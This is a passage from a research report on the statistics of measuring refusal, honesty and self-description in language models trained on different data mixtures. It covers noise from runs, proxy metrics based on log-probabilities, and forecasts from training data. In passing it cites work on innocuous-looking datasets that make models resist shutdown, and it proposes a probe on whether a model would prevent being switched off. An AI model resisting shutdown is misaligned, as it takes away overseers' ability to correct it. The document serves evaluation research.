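Nobody appears to have repeated full pretraining runs to measure honesty or personality scores. For self-description, the best evidence is still the three Turkish models that failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 identity trials. If all three had the same true failure rate of 20%, chance in the trials would give the counts a standard deviation of about 2.8. It was 7.5, so the seeds almost certainly mattered. In Friedrich and colleagues' image generator, the unsafe rate varied by less than five points across five seeds.

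### Noise from prompts, sampling and judges

Even for a single trained model, the measured failure rate is noisy. A rate of 20% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if the model answers each prompt once. At a rate near 50%, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

This error has two parts. Their figures for how much failure rates differ between prompts imply that the choice of 500 prompts contributes about 1.5 points and the randomness of single answers about 1.6. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Collecting 20 answers per prompt reduces the second part to about 0.4 points but leaves the first unchanged. With 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, the sampling error was 0.15 points.

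In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five sampling seeds. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts did not get the same label every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. A refusal rate varies much less than the individual answers because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

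Label stability also varies with the subject of the prompts. For the same model, 89% of copyright requests had unstable labels, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. A test with many copyright requests would therefore need more answers per prompt.

Using the same prompts for every proxy model removes much of the error from prompt choice, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for all of them. Chang and colleagues built models on different pretraining runs of one recipe. For two of these models, the difference in failure rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if both were tested on the same 500 prompts, and about 2.2 points if they were tested on two separate sets.

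Rewording the same requests is a less effective way to enlarge a test than adding new ones. Suppose a developer writes five versions of each of 100 requests, and the answers to any two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 500 prompts then provide about as much information as 167 unrelated ones. At a refusal rate of 20%, the standard error would be 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 for 500 unrelated prompts.

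Judge errors, by contrast, do not average out with more data. When two people checked a sample of WildGuard's labels, they counted 30% of the answers as failures, while WildGuard had counted 55%. It had flagged about 98% of the failures they found, but also about 37% of the other answers. If these error rates were the same for every mixture, a true difference of ten points would appear as about six. That would shrink the fitted effects without changing their order.

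An error rate that changed with the mixture would be worse, because the judge's mistakes would appear in the regression as effects of the data. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the judge's accuracy depended on the recipe, but with about 16 checked answers per recipe, they could have missed a fairly large difference. A developer could use a second judge to check whether a mixture's effect remains when the second judge replaces the first. In Larsen's study, two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels.

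### Separating the sources of noise

A simple binomial regression treats every answer as independent. For one of the 150 models, with about 64,000 answers, it would give a standard error of roughly 0.2 points. But a single model's failure rate estimates its recipe's long-run average with a standard error of 3.4 points. The regression would therefore show differences between runs as statistically significant effects of the data.

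A binomial model with random effects avoids this. Suppose *p* is the probability that a given model fails on prompt *i*. The model came from mixture *m*, pretraining run *r* and post-training seed *s*. Then

log-odds(p) = f(x_m) + u_m + v_mr + w_mrs + d_i + e_mri.

The first term, f(x_m), is the mixing law, calculated from the proportions x_m. Each of the others is a random amount with an average of zero:

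- u_m is how far the mixture's true log-odds lie from the fitted curve.
- v_mr is the effect of the pretraining run, and w_mrs that of the post-training seed.
- d_i is the difficulty of the prompt for all models.
- e_mri is the extra difficulty of that prompt for one pretraining run.

Sampling variation is then modelled by treating the number of failures in 20 answers as binomial with probability *p*. The low correlation between runs on the same recipe comes from e_mri, which largely averages out over many prompts. The differences in average rate between runs come mainly from v_mr, which remains however many prompts are used.

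The developer can estimate the sampling noise from several answers to one prompt, w_mrs from several post-trained copies of one base model, and v_mr from several pretraining runs on one mixture. If every mixture has only one run and one seed, the developer cannot separate u_m, v_mr and w_mrs, and so cannot tell a bad formula from a noisy outcome.

### How to spend 60 runs

Suppose a developer can train 60 base models and post-train each one once. The table compares four ways to use them. We use the noise between runs from Chang and colleagues (3.4 points, including the post-training seed) and assume that the true averages lie about 2 points from the fitted curve. The effect in the third column is the change in the failure rate when one domain's share rises by one standard deviation.

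| Design | Highest possible R² | Standard error of one domain's effect | Uncertainty of the noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mixtures once | 0.49 | 0.51 points | No estimate |
| 40 mixtures once, 10 twice | 0.49 for single runs | 0.53 points | 22% |
| 30 mixtures twice | 0.66 | 0.58 points | 13% |
| 20 mixtures three times | 0.74 | 0.63 points | 11% |

The R² column is misleading on its own. Repeating every mixture instead of adding new ones raises the highest possible R², because the averages are less noisy, but it makes the estimated effects less precise, because a new mixture provides information about the curve as well as the noise. Chen, Murray and colleagues derived a rule for loss under which 60 mixtures are enough for 19 domains, but 20 are enough for only five.

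Some repeats are still necessary. Suppose the regression misses the rates of new runs by a typical 4 points. If repeated runs show typical noise of 3.4 points, the curve's own error is only about 2.1 points, and a better formula could improve the predictions only slightly. If the noise is 2 points, the curve's own error is about 3.5, and the developer should look for a missing domain or a bend in the curve. With 60 single runs, the developer can't tell which is true without borrowing a noise estimate from someone else's models.

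The second design is therefore the best of the four for most purposes. The standard error of each effect is only about 3% larger than with 60 separate mixtures, and the design gives a usable estimate of the noise. The ten repeated mixtures should cover the whole range of expected refusal rates, since the noise may differ between a mixture with a 5% rate and one with a 50% rate.

Noise may also depend on model size. Among 12 models with 300 million parameters from a single recipe, Chang and colleagues measured failure rates from 63.5% to 77.5%. Among 12 with a billion parameters, the rates ranged from 46.2% to 51.9%. Some of the smaller models came from runs with a longer training schedule, which may explain part of their wider range. Even so, a developer should repeat runs at the size of the proxies rather than assume the noise is the same as in larger models.

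Extra post-training runs reduce the noise with little extra compute. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, pretraining a billion-parameter model took about 745 hours on H200 chips, while post-training and testing it took about 32. Post-training every base model twice would add 4% to the compute and remove about 19% of the variance between models trained on the same mixture. Post-training each one four times would add 12% and remove about 28%. The rest of the variance comes from the pretraining runs, and it would take about 12 of those to reduce the standard error of one mixture's average to one point.

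## Proxy metrics read from a model's probabilities

A developer could give every proxy model the same written refusal and record the probability the model gives to each token in it, instead of sampling answers and having a judge label them. This takes a single pass through the text and can reveal a tendency too weak to appear in 500 sampled answers.

Scoring fixed texts eliminates the error from random answers, but the choice of prompts still matters, and so do differences between pretraining runs.

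Most tests of this idea concern capabilities, where the fixed text is a correct answer.

### Bits per byte and the signal-to-noise ratio

Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower values are better. If a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of 1/1,024, the result is 10 bits divided by 20 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte.

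*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) compares this measure with the usual scores on 30 benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. For example, if the refusal rates in a swarm average 50% and range from 40% to 60%, the signal is 0.4. If the last checkpoints of a typical run also average 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the noise is 0.04 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

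The table shows some of their results. The last two columns give the share of pairs of pretraining corpora that rank in the same order whether the models have 150 million parameters or a billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
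| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings to passages) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Bits per byte improved these comparisons on 90% of the benchmarks. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models solve so few problems that their usual scores are mostly noise.

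Heineman and colleagues use the same metric for small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not how well it predicts the number of problems solved. Magnusson and colleagues tested that harder prediction with a similar metric, the probability of the correct answer. On two programming benchmarks, it put about 80% of pairs in the right order by the large models' actual scores. On two mathematics benchmarks, predictions were close to chance and improved only when the large models were also judged by probability. Similarly, a refusal metric might be easy to forecast from small models and still have little to do with how often the large model refuses.

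A developer might be able to estimate the noise in a proxy metric from the last checkpoints of a single run, without repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). This method probably doesn't work for refusal, though, because one run could settle early into refusing a certain kind of request and another into answering it, and both would then look stable from checkpoint to checkpoint.

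Dropping the noisiest parts also improved some benchmarks. Using only 16 of the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, raised the share of pairs that small models ordered correctly by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. A developer could likewise drop noisy categories of harmful requests, but the metric would then not cover them.

### Statistics over expert solutions

Bits per byte gives every token's loss equal weight, although some tokens matter much more than others. Patel and colleagues gave models complete solutions written by stronger models and calculated ten statistics at each token. Suppose the next token in the solution is "4", and a model gives "4" a probability of 0.20, "2" a probability of 0.50 and "3" a probability of 0.25. The loss on this token is 1.61. The right token ranks third, so the model's top choice is wrong but the right token is among its top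 three. The margin of error, which is the difference between the top probability and that of the right token, is 0.30. Other statistics include the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

Each statistic m is then averaged over the solution with weights w:

Φ = Σ_t w_t m_t / Σ_t w_t.

Combining ten statistics with eight sets of token weights gives 80 proxy metrics, all from the same pass through the text. One set weights all tokens equally, and others give more weight to rare tokens, common tokens or places where the model is uncertain.

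The main test used six difficult benchmarks and 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues chose or fitted each predictor on four of the benchmarks, using 60% of the models, and then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
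| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

No single metric was enough, since even the best one, chosen with hindsight, reached only 0.62. The metric most frequently chosen on its own was how often the model's top token matched the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. The best sets of three metrics often included the model's entropy at uncertain points. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, it may predict the right technical term but spread its probability over several possible next steps.

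The second test was to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora. With very small models, one metric ordered over 85% of pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model. The metric was the share of tokens that were among the model's top five predictions, weighted towards common tokens. Ranking the corpora equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as this metric did. The metric appears to have been the best of the 80 on these same corpora, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

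The weighting should be useful for refusal, which can depend on one or two tokens near the start of an answer. Combining 80 metrics would be harder, because the developer would have to fit the combination to measured refusal rates. With 20 or 30 post-trained models, a regression on 80 metrics could match those rates almost perfectly by chance, so choosing two or three metrics in advance would be safer.

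### Log-probability gaps for behaviour

A correct solution is a natural reference text, because a better model should generally give it a higher probability. For a behaviour, the developer needs two texts, since a mixture with more dialogue could make both refusals and helpful answers more probable. The obvious measure is the gap between their log-probabilities,

G = log P(A | x) − log P(B | x),

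where x is the prompt. The table gives a version for each of the three behaviours. These are proposals, and researchers have so far tested only parts of them.

| Behaviour | Prompt x | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful request | A refusal | The start of a helpful answer |
| Honesty | A factual question | A true statement | A false statement |
| Self-description | A question about the model | "I would accept being switched off" | "I would try to prevent it" |

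Suppose the refusal "I can't do that." has 6 tokens, the compliant opening "Sure, here are the steps you should follow." has 10, and a model gives them the following log-probabilities.

| | Refusal | Compliant opening | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a harmful request | −9.0 | −11.0 | +2.0 |
| After a harmful request, per token | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| After a harmless request | −12.0 | −12.5 | +0.5 |
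| Harmful minus harmless | +3.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful minus harmless, per token | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The raw gap of 2.0 means that the refusal is about 7.4 times as probable as the compliant opening. But longer texts usually have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. Dividing by length corrects for this, and in the example it reverses the sign of the gap. The reversed sign is not necessarily more accurate. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking based on them may not match what a model writes.

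A difference in length can distort the comparison even when the developer uses the same two texts for every mixture. Suppose the refusal has 6 tokens and the compliant opening has 10. If a new mixture raises the log-probability of all text by 0.05 per token, the refusal gains 0.3 and the compliant opening gains 0.5. The raw gap shrinks by 0.2, although the model has only become better at predicting text. The simplest remedy is to write pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

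The last two rows of the table correct for how likely each wording is in general. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced this correction for multiple-choice tests. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase from the same kind of task. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But neither this correction nor averaging over tokens is always better. On HellaSwag, this correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging raised it to 77.2%.

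For refusal, the correction can also hide a real change. Suppose a mixture with more polite forum posts raises the refusal's log-probability by 2 after every request. The gap rises from 2.0 to 4.0 on the harmful request and from 0.5 to 2.5 on the harmless one, but the corrected gap stays at 1.5. The model has become more likely to refuse everything, which a developer concerned about over-refusal needs to know. It is therefore better to record the gaps for harmful and harmless requests separately. The difference between them measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

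Another problem with the gap between true and false statements is that it mostly measures knowledge. To get closer to measuring honesty, the developer could calculate the gap twice, once for the plain question and once after a user has endorsed the false statement. If the gap falls from 3.0 to −0.5, the true statement's share of the two statements' combined probability drops from 95% to 38%. The model evidently has the relevant knowledge, so the drop of 3.5 measures sycophancy.

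Magnusson and colleagues tested a metric similar to the true-false gap, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. In small models, this margin predicted which corpora were best no better than accuracy did. The probability of the correct answer alone did better on half of the ten benchmarks, and so did the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong. This suggests that these two probabilities partly measured how familiar a model was with the subject, which helps to predict knowledge but not whether a model will refuse. A gap removes much of the effect of familiarity, and may also remove the advantage that the two probabilities have in small models. A gap between log probabilities could behave differently, but that needs testing.

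### Many possible wordings

A model can refuse in many ways, so the probability of a refusal is split among the different wordings. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this problem with a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is equally sensible and not among the options.

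*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals by a small Llama model, yet its log-probability separated refused prompts from answered ones only moderately well. The values were also extremely low, even for prompts that the model refused. In one test, the best cut-off on the fitted log-probabilities was about −28, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. That is strange for such a common opening. One possible cause is that the scored text was formatted differently from the model's real answers, and a developer should check for this before trusting any gap in log-probability.

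Adding up the probabilities of several refusal wordings makes the score more reliable. Suppose a model trained on one mixture gives "I can't" and "I'm sorry" probabilities of 0.30 each, and a model trained on another gives them 0.10 and 0.50. Both models refuse about 60% of the time, but the log-probability of "I can't" alone is 1.1 lower for the second.

The wordings should also be ones the models would plausibly use. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested how well models judge sentences with a certain kind of emphasis. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking the model to choose between two sentences worked much better than comparing the sentences' probabilities. The paper suggests this is because models rarely produce such emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities less reliable. A developer could reduce this problem by collecting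 real answers from several post-trained proxies and using the same set for every mixture.

The gap between two log-probabilities depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. If a refusal has a probability of one in a billion and a compliant answer one in a hundred billion, the gap is a large 4.6, but the model will almost never write either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) raises this objection to ranking accuracy, the share of fixed pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. It cites earlier evidence that ranking accuracy correlates only weakly with how often people or judges prefer the model's own answers.

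### Opening tokens and whole answers

The option letter a model ranks as its most probable first token does not always match the answer it writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions about public issues and compared the most probable letter to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed on up to 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, which the letter probabilities did not predict. Stricter format instructions usually reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

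The first token can also match an option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

Refusals are easier to measure from a model's probabilities, because chat models tend to open them in a few fixed ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) uses one opening token as a marker, since it begins most refusals and few compliant answers. This marker may not work for every data mixture, because a model trained on more customer-service text might begin both "I can't help" and "I'd be happy to help" with the same token. Scoring the first five to ten tokens would distinguish these openings, but it would miss a refusal that comes only at the end of an answer, after helpful background.

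Scoring a much longer text creates a different problem if the developer averages over tokens. Even if the probability of a refusal's first word jumps from 0.01 to 0.90, the average log-probability over a 60-token refusal rises by only 0.075, which small changes in style could easily outweigh.

### Base models and the assistant role

Log-probabilities are especially convenient for base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers began ranking options by probability partly because base models follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpreted. By measuring a gap in log-probabilities, a developer could score every proxy before any post-training.

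The size of the gap between two answers' probabilities is more useful than which answer is more probable. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models on 206 questions from the World Values Survey in several formats. In most cases, the base model changed its top answer more often than its tuned version did, even though its probabilities shifted less. The base model's probabilities were closer together, so small shifts were enough to change its top answer.

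Such a gap is harder to interpret. A base model has no role of its own, so after a transcript of a user's request it predicts how a document like that would continue. A mixture with many chatbot logs could produce a large gap because refusals are common in those logs, and post-training might then remove the tendency to refuse. The opposite risk is that fine-tuning introduces a behaviour the base model barely showed, as happened with the Olmo models' denials of having feelings. A developer could give every proxy the same short round of fine-tuning before scoring it. That takes more compute, but the gap would then be measured on a model closer to an assistant.

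### Forced choice and free answers

A developer can avoid the problem of wording by showing the model two options and asking for a letter, as in the two-option misalignment questions. But a forced choice can suppress the behaviour being measured. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two models questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, with and without answer options. With options, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama 3.1 8B had refused in most of its ten answers without options. Their accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the rest. The probabilities of the letters would therefore have shown what the models knew, but almost nothing about whether they would refuse when no options were given.

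*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a similar pattern for false refusals. When asked to judge whether texts were offensive, several models refused more often if the prompt did not force an answer.

For other behaviours, the format changes the result but does not remove it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA was 79.3% with options and 85.0% without, and the share of answers free of sycophancy was 19.6 percentage points higher without options. Part of each difference may come from the grading, because a program extracted the chosen letters while a language model judged the free answers. These differences would matter for ranking mixtures only if they varied from mixture to mixture, which the experiment did not test because it did not vary the training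 data.

Better evidence supports using probabilities to measure choices when the format stays the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's scores for single-token options as a measure of how much it values each one. To check the method, the researchers trained an open model to have two known levels of risk aversion and recovered both levels from choices the model had never encountered. An option's position also affected the choice, so each pair should appear in both orders.

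Shen and colleagues looked at whether such measurements extend to other situations. They measured a model's values in three ways: the probability of the option letter, the perplexity of the full answer and the text the model generated. Perplexity was the most stable when they changed the prompt or the order of the options. But the values measured by all three methods mostly correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with how the same model rated actions in everyday scenarios. A stable metric can therefore still predict behaviour poorly, and this study compared the metrics only with ratings of actions, not with actions themselves. *GYROval* (2026) reviews other comparisons of forced and open formats and finds that they differ in the direction of the effect.

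The refusal rate of a finished product can also include refusals that the model did not write. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on harmless requests that sound harmful. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. No metric based on the model's probabilities could predict the percentage blocked by the filter.

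### Criteria for a valid proxy metric

A proxy metric for refusal should vary more between mixtures than between seeds. The signal-to-noise ratio is a quick check, but it uses the largest difference between models as its signal, and that difference tends to grow as the developer adds models, even if they differ only by chance. A better test is to split the variance into parts due to the mixture, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. For the failure rates that Chang and colleagues measured, the recipe accounted for about 49% of the variance. A proxy metric with a recipe share of 80% would be much easier to fit, but it would also need to track refusal.

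The metric must track the behaviour rate across mixtures, not only across model sizes. Suppose two small models have gaps of 1 and 2 and refusal rates of 22% and 20%, while two large models have gaps of 5 and 6 and rates of 62% and 60%. The correlation over all four is 0.96. But at each size the mixture with the larger gap has the lower refusal rate, so a developer who used the gap to choose a mixture would choose wrongly at both sizes. Patel and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 may partly reflect size, since their models varied so widely in size. Their ranking of the 25 corpora is more relevant because it compared models of equal size.

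The relationship also has to hold after post-training, because in the 4chan experiment preference optimisation turned the least toxic base model into the most toxic one.

A researcher could use the DataDecide models to test all three criteria with fairly little compute. They could calculate the gaps for the 75 base models with a billion parameters each, post-train them as Chang and colleagues did, and calculate the gaps again. Comparing both sets with measured refusal rates would show whether scoring base models is enough. With three pretraining runs and two post-training seeds per recipe, noise in the refusal rates would limit the correlation to about 0.88, even for a perfect metric. With 25 recipes, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.80. The researcher should also repeat the calculation without the one recipe whose failure rate was far higher than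 the others', since it could produce a correlation on its own.

A metric that passed this test would save little compute if the proxy models stayed the same size, because pretraining them uses most of the compute. Smaller proxies would save much more, but the developer would then also have to show that gaps in small models predict refusal in large ones.

Searching for the mixture with the best gap can also select one that improves the gap without changing the behaviour, for example because its documents happen to contain the scored refusals. The developer should keep the scored texts out of the training data and, before relying on the chosen mixture, sample answers from a model trained on it.

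## Predictions made from the data before training

Scoring fixed texts still requires a trained proxy for every mixture. Some researchers have tried to avoid that training. They run the candidate data through an existing model, measure how the model represents it, and use this to predict how training on it would change the model's behaviour. So far they have tested this on data for fine-tuning and preference optimisation, not on pretraining mixtures.

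Reading the training data is often not enough to predict how a model will behave. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause a behaviour such as resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials on 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset causes. Guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model scored 86%. The search used to create the datasets favoured effects that are hard to foresee, so people may do better on ordinary data.

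### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied data with a hidden bias. For example, a model told to love pandas continued lists of numbers, and the team removed anything that mentioned or hinted at pandas. A model fine-tuned on the remaining examples still named the panda as its favourite animal more often. They tried to predict such changes in four steps:

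1. Run the original model on each training example, and record its hidden state (the numbers that represent the text so far) at the last token in every layer.
2. Average these states over all n examples, separately for each layer l: h^(l) = (1/n) Σ_i h_i^(l).
3. Ask the original model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its activations a^(l) in every layer, giving a^(l) + α · h^(l).
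4. Sample ten answers to each question. The share that mention pandas is the predicted rate.

Making the prediction doesn't change the model's parameters. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. A plain average also contains everything else the examples have in common, such as being lists of numbers, unlike the directions used in activation steering, which separate two sets of texts.

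The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are accurate. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction, but the predicted rise is about a seventh of the actual one. The method also underestimated Qwen2.5-32B's preference for pandas, predicting 23.2% when the result was 63.4%.

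The New York prediction was in the wrong direction, since the preference fell instead of rising. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the bias lowered the preference even further, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. A prediction based on an average of the data can't capture an effect that fine-tuning on any data would have. This matters less to a developer who only wants to compare two mixtures, because both predictions would miss the same effect.

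Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, two of ordinary instructions and two of code. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 40.75% to between 41.85% and 47.85%. The predictions missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, hardly better than the 4.2 points from assuming no change. They also gave both instruction datasets higher rates than either code dataset, the reverse of the actual order.

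### The choice of scaling coefficient

The coefficient α sets how strongly the average acts on the model. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". In their appendix, they describe choosing the largest α that brings out the behaviour while the model still writes coherent text. If "best" instead meant closest to the fine-tuned model's result, they would have used the result they were trying to predict to choose α.

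The safety results fit the second rule. For the two instruction datasets, α = 1 predicted 43.25% and 46.90%, fairly close to the true rates of 41.85% and 44.85%. The reported predictions, 47.25% and 52.10%, used α = 2 and were further off.

This rule does not require a fine-tuned model, so its result is a prediction in that sense. But it can hardly ever predict a fall, because the model is unchanged at α = 0 and so the highest rate in the range can't be below the starting rate, apart from sampling noise. The rises it can predict are also limited, because Qwen3-14B began to write nonsense at about α = 3. In a sweep for Reagan, no combination of α and number of examples gave a rate above 21.4%. The size of a prediction therefore depends partly on how large α can get before the model's output breaks down, which has little to do with how much the model would learn.

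Even the direction is sometimes doubtful. For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. If the average pointed towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have made the model safer. A random vector lowered the rate to about 36%, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe.

Wang and colleagues also set predictions to zero when they differed from the original rate by less than a threshold that varied by model and task. This makes the results on ordinary data look cleaner than they were. A fairer test would fix α and the threshold on some datasets and then predict the effects of other datasets.

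Every example in the biased datasets came from the biased source, and the team left mixtures of biased and ordinary examples for later work. Pretraining data is always such a mixture. If 1% of the documents carry a signal, the average contains only a hundredth of it, and multiplying that average by 100 would amplify everything else in it too. Yet in experiments by Tice and colleagues, about 1% of documents was enough to change a model's choices substantially. A developer would therefore have to score those documents as a separate domain.

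### Forecasts for unseen models and datasets

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a given kind of failure. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and excessive refusal. They tested their predictions on models and datasets that they had not used for fitting.

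Their method uses language models' judgements of the data instead of hidden states. One model samples the dataset and reports any harmful patterns, and another rates how coherently the data encourages a given failure. A logistic regression combines this rating with the highest rating for any failure, how often the given failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the original model showed it. The regression's AUROC was 0.80, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

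This is better evidence of real prediction than the panda result, but it is less certain than it would be with 426 independent test cases, because the cases come from only nine datasets, six of which are versions of one chat collection. The method also predicts only a yes-or-no outcome based on multiple-choice questions, not how often a behaviour occurs.

Chen, Lee and colleagues also broke down the variance in whether a failure appeared by source. The kind of failure explained 8%, the dataset 33% and the model 19%. The other 40% came from specific combinations of model and dataset, or from noise between runs. A score that depends only on the data could not explain that 40%, which is a reason to measure the data using the model that will be trained on it.

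### Predicting changes in Olmo's values

In 2026, another group of researchers tried this with Olmo 3 7B. They ranked 265 values, such as responsiveness to trauma and luxury, after each stage of training. The test had 43,960 requests, each involving a choice between two values. A judge compared Olmo's answer with reference answers that ranged from strongly against each value to strongly in favour of it, and the value that the answer favoured more won. The researchers then gave each value i a score s_i, so that

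P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during preference optimisation. Fine-tuning moved safety-related values up, and preference optimisation moved them down again. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo's preference data for concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and similarly found that training on that data made the model easier to trick into harmful answers.

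To predict the changes, the researchers represented each training example in one of three ways:

- Activations: how the model's internal state differs between the preferred and the rejected answer, or, for supervised fine-tuning, between the dataset's answer and the model's own.
- Gradients: the change in the internal state that would most reduce the training loss.
- Text embeddings: the same differences as for activations, but measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors.

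They also derived a direction for each value from the reference answers, and used the average projection of the training examples onto that direction as the value's predicted change. They compared only the order of the predicted and actual changes, because almost any dataset might line up somewhat with a given direction.

Most of the correlations were positive. Activations worked better for preference optimisation, while text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Olmo on buggy code, some safety-related values fell. The embeddings could not predict this because the requests looked harmless, but activations predicted it moderately well. A 1% sample of a dataset gave about the same predictions as the full dataset, so scoring a large corpus might take little compute.

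The researchers nevertheless call their results "somewhat inconclusive". In one set of preferences about harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but Olmo became less safe. Even the preferred answers were less safe than those Olmo would have written. The effect of the data therefore depended on how the model already behaved, which comparing preferred and rejected answers did not measure.

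### Refusal as a confound

Much of the signal in these predictions may come from how readily a model refuses. For some values, the reference answers most in favour of the value were mostly refusals, so a model that refuses more will score higher on all of those values. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable reference answers that were refusals. In many frontier models, this score correlated strongly with the ranking of values, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

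A method could therefore appear to predict 265 changes when it had predicted only whether the model would refuse more or less. Suppose the predicted and actual changes have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the refusal score. The correlation that remains after accounting for refusal is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.02.

The predictions for Olmo sometimes beat the refusal score, so they reflected more than this one tendency. A developer also cannot use the refusal score to predict whether refusals will rise or fall, but could often do so with the method.

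The researchers made a second test from requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with no refusals among the reference answers. The changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Values related to safety also tend to change together in ordinary answers, so removing refusals from a test is not enough to make its values independent.

Refusals could confound a regression for any other behaviour in the same way. If a test of honesty counts false answers, a model that refuses half the questions will give fewer false answers without being more honest. A mixing law could fit the rate of false answers well but be predicting refusal instead of honesty. Self-description has a similar problem, because "As an AI, I can't do that" both refuses a request and describes the model. A developer should therefore measure the refusal rate for every mixture, and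 check whether the regression still predicts honesty or self-description among models that refuse equally often.

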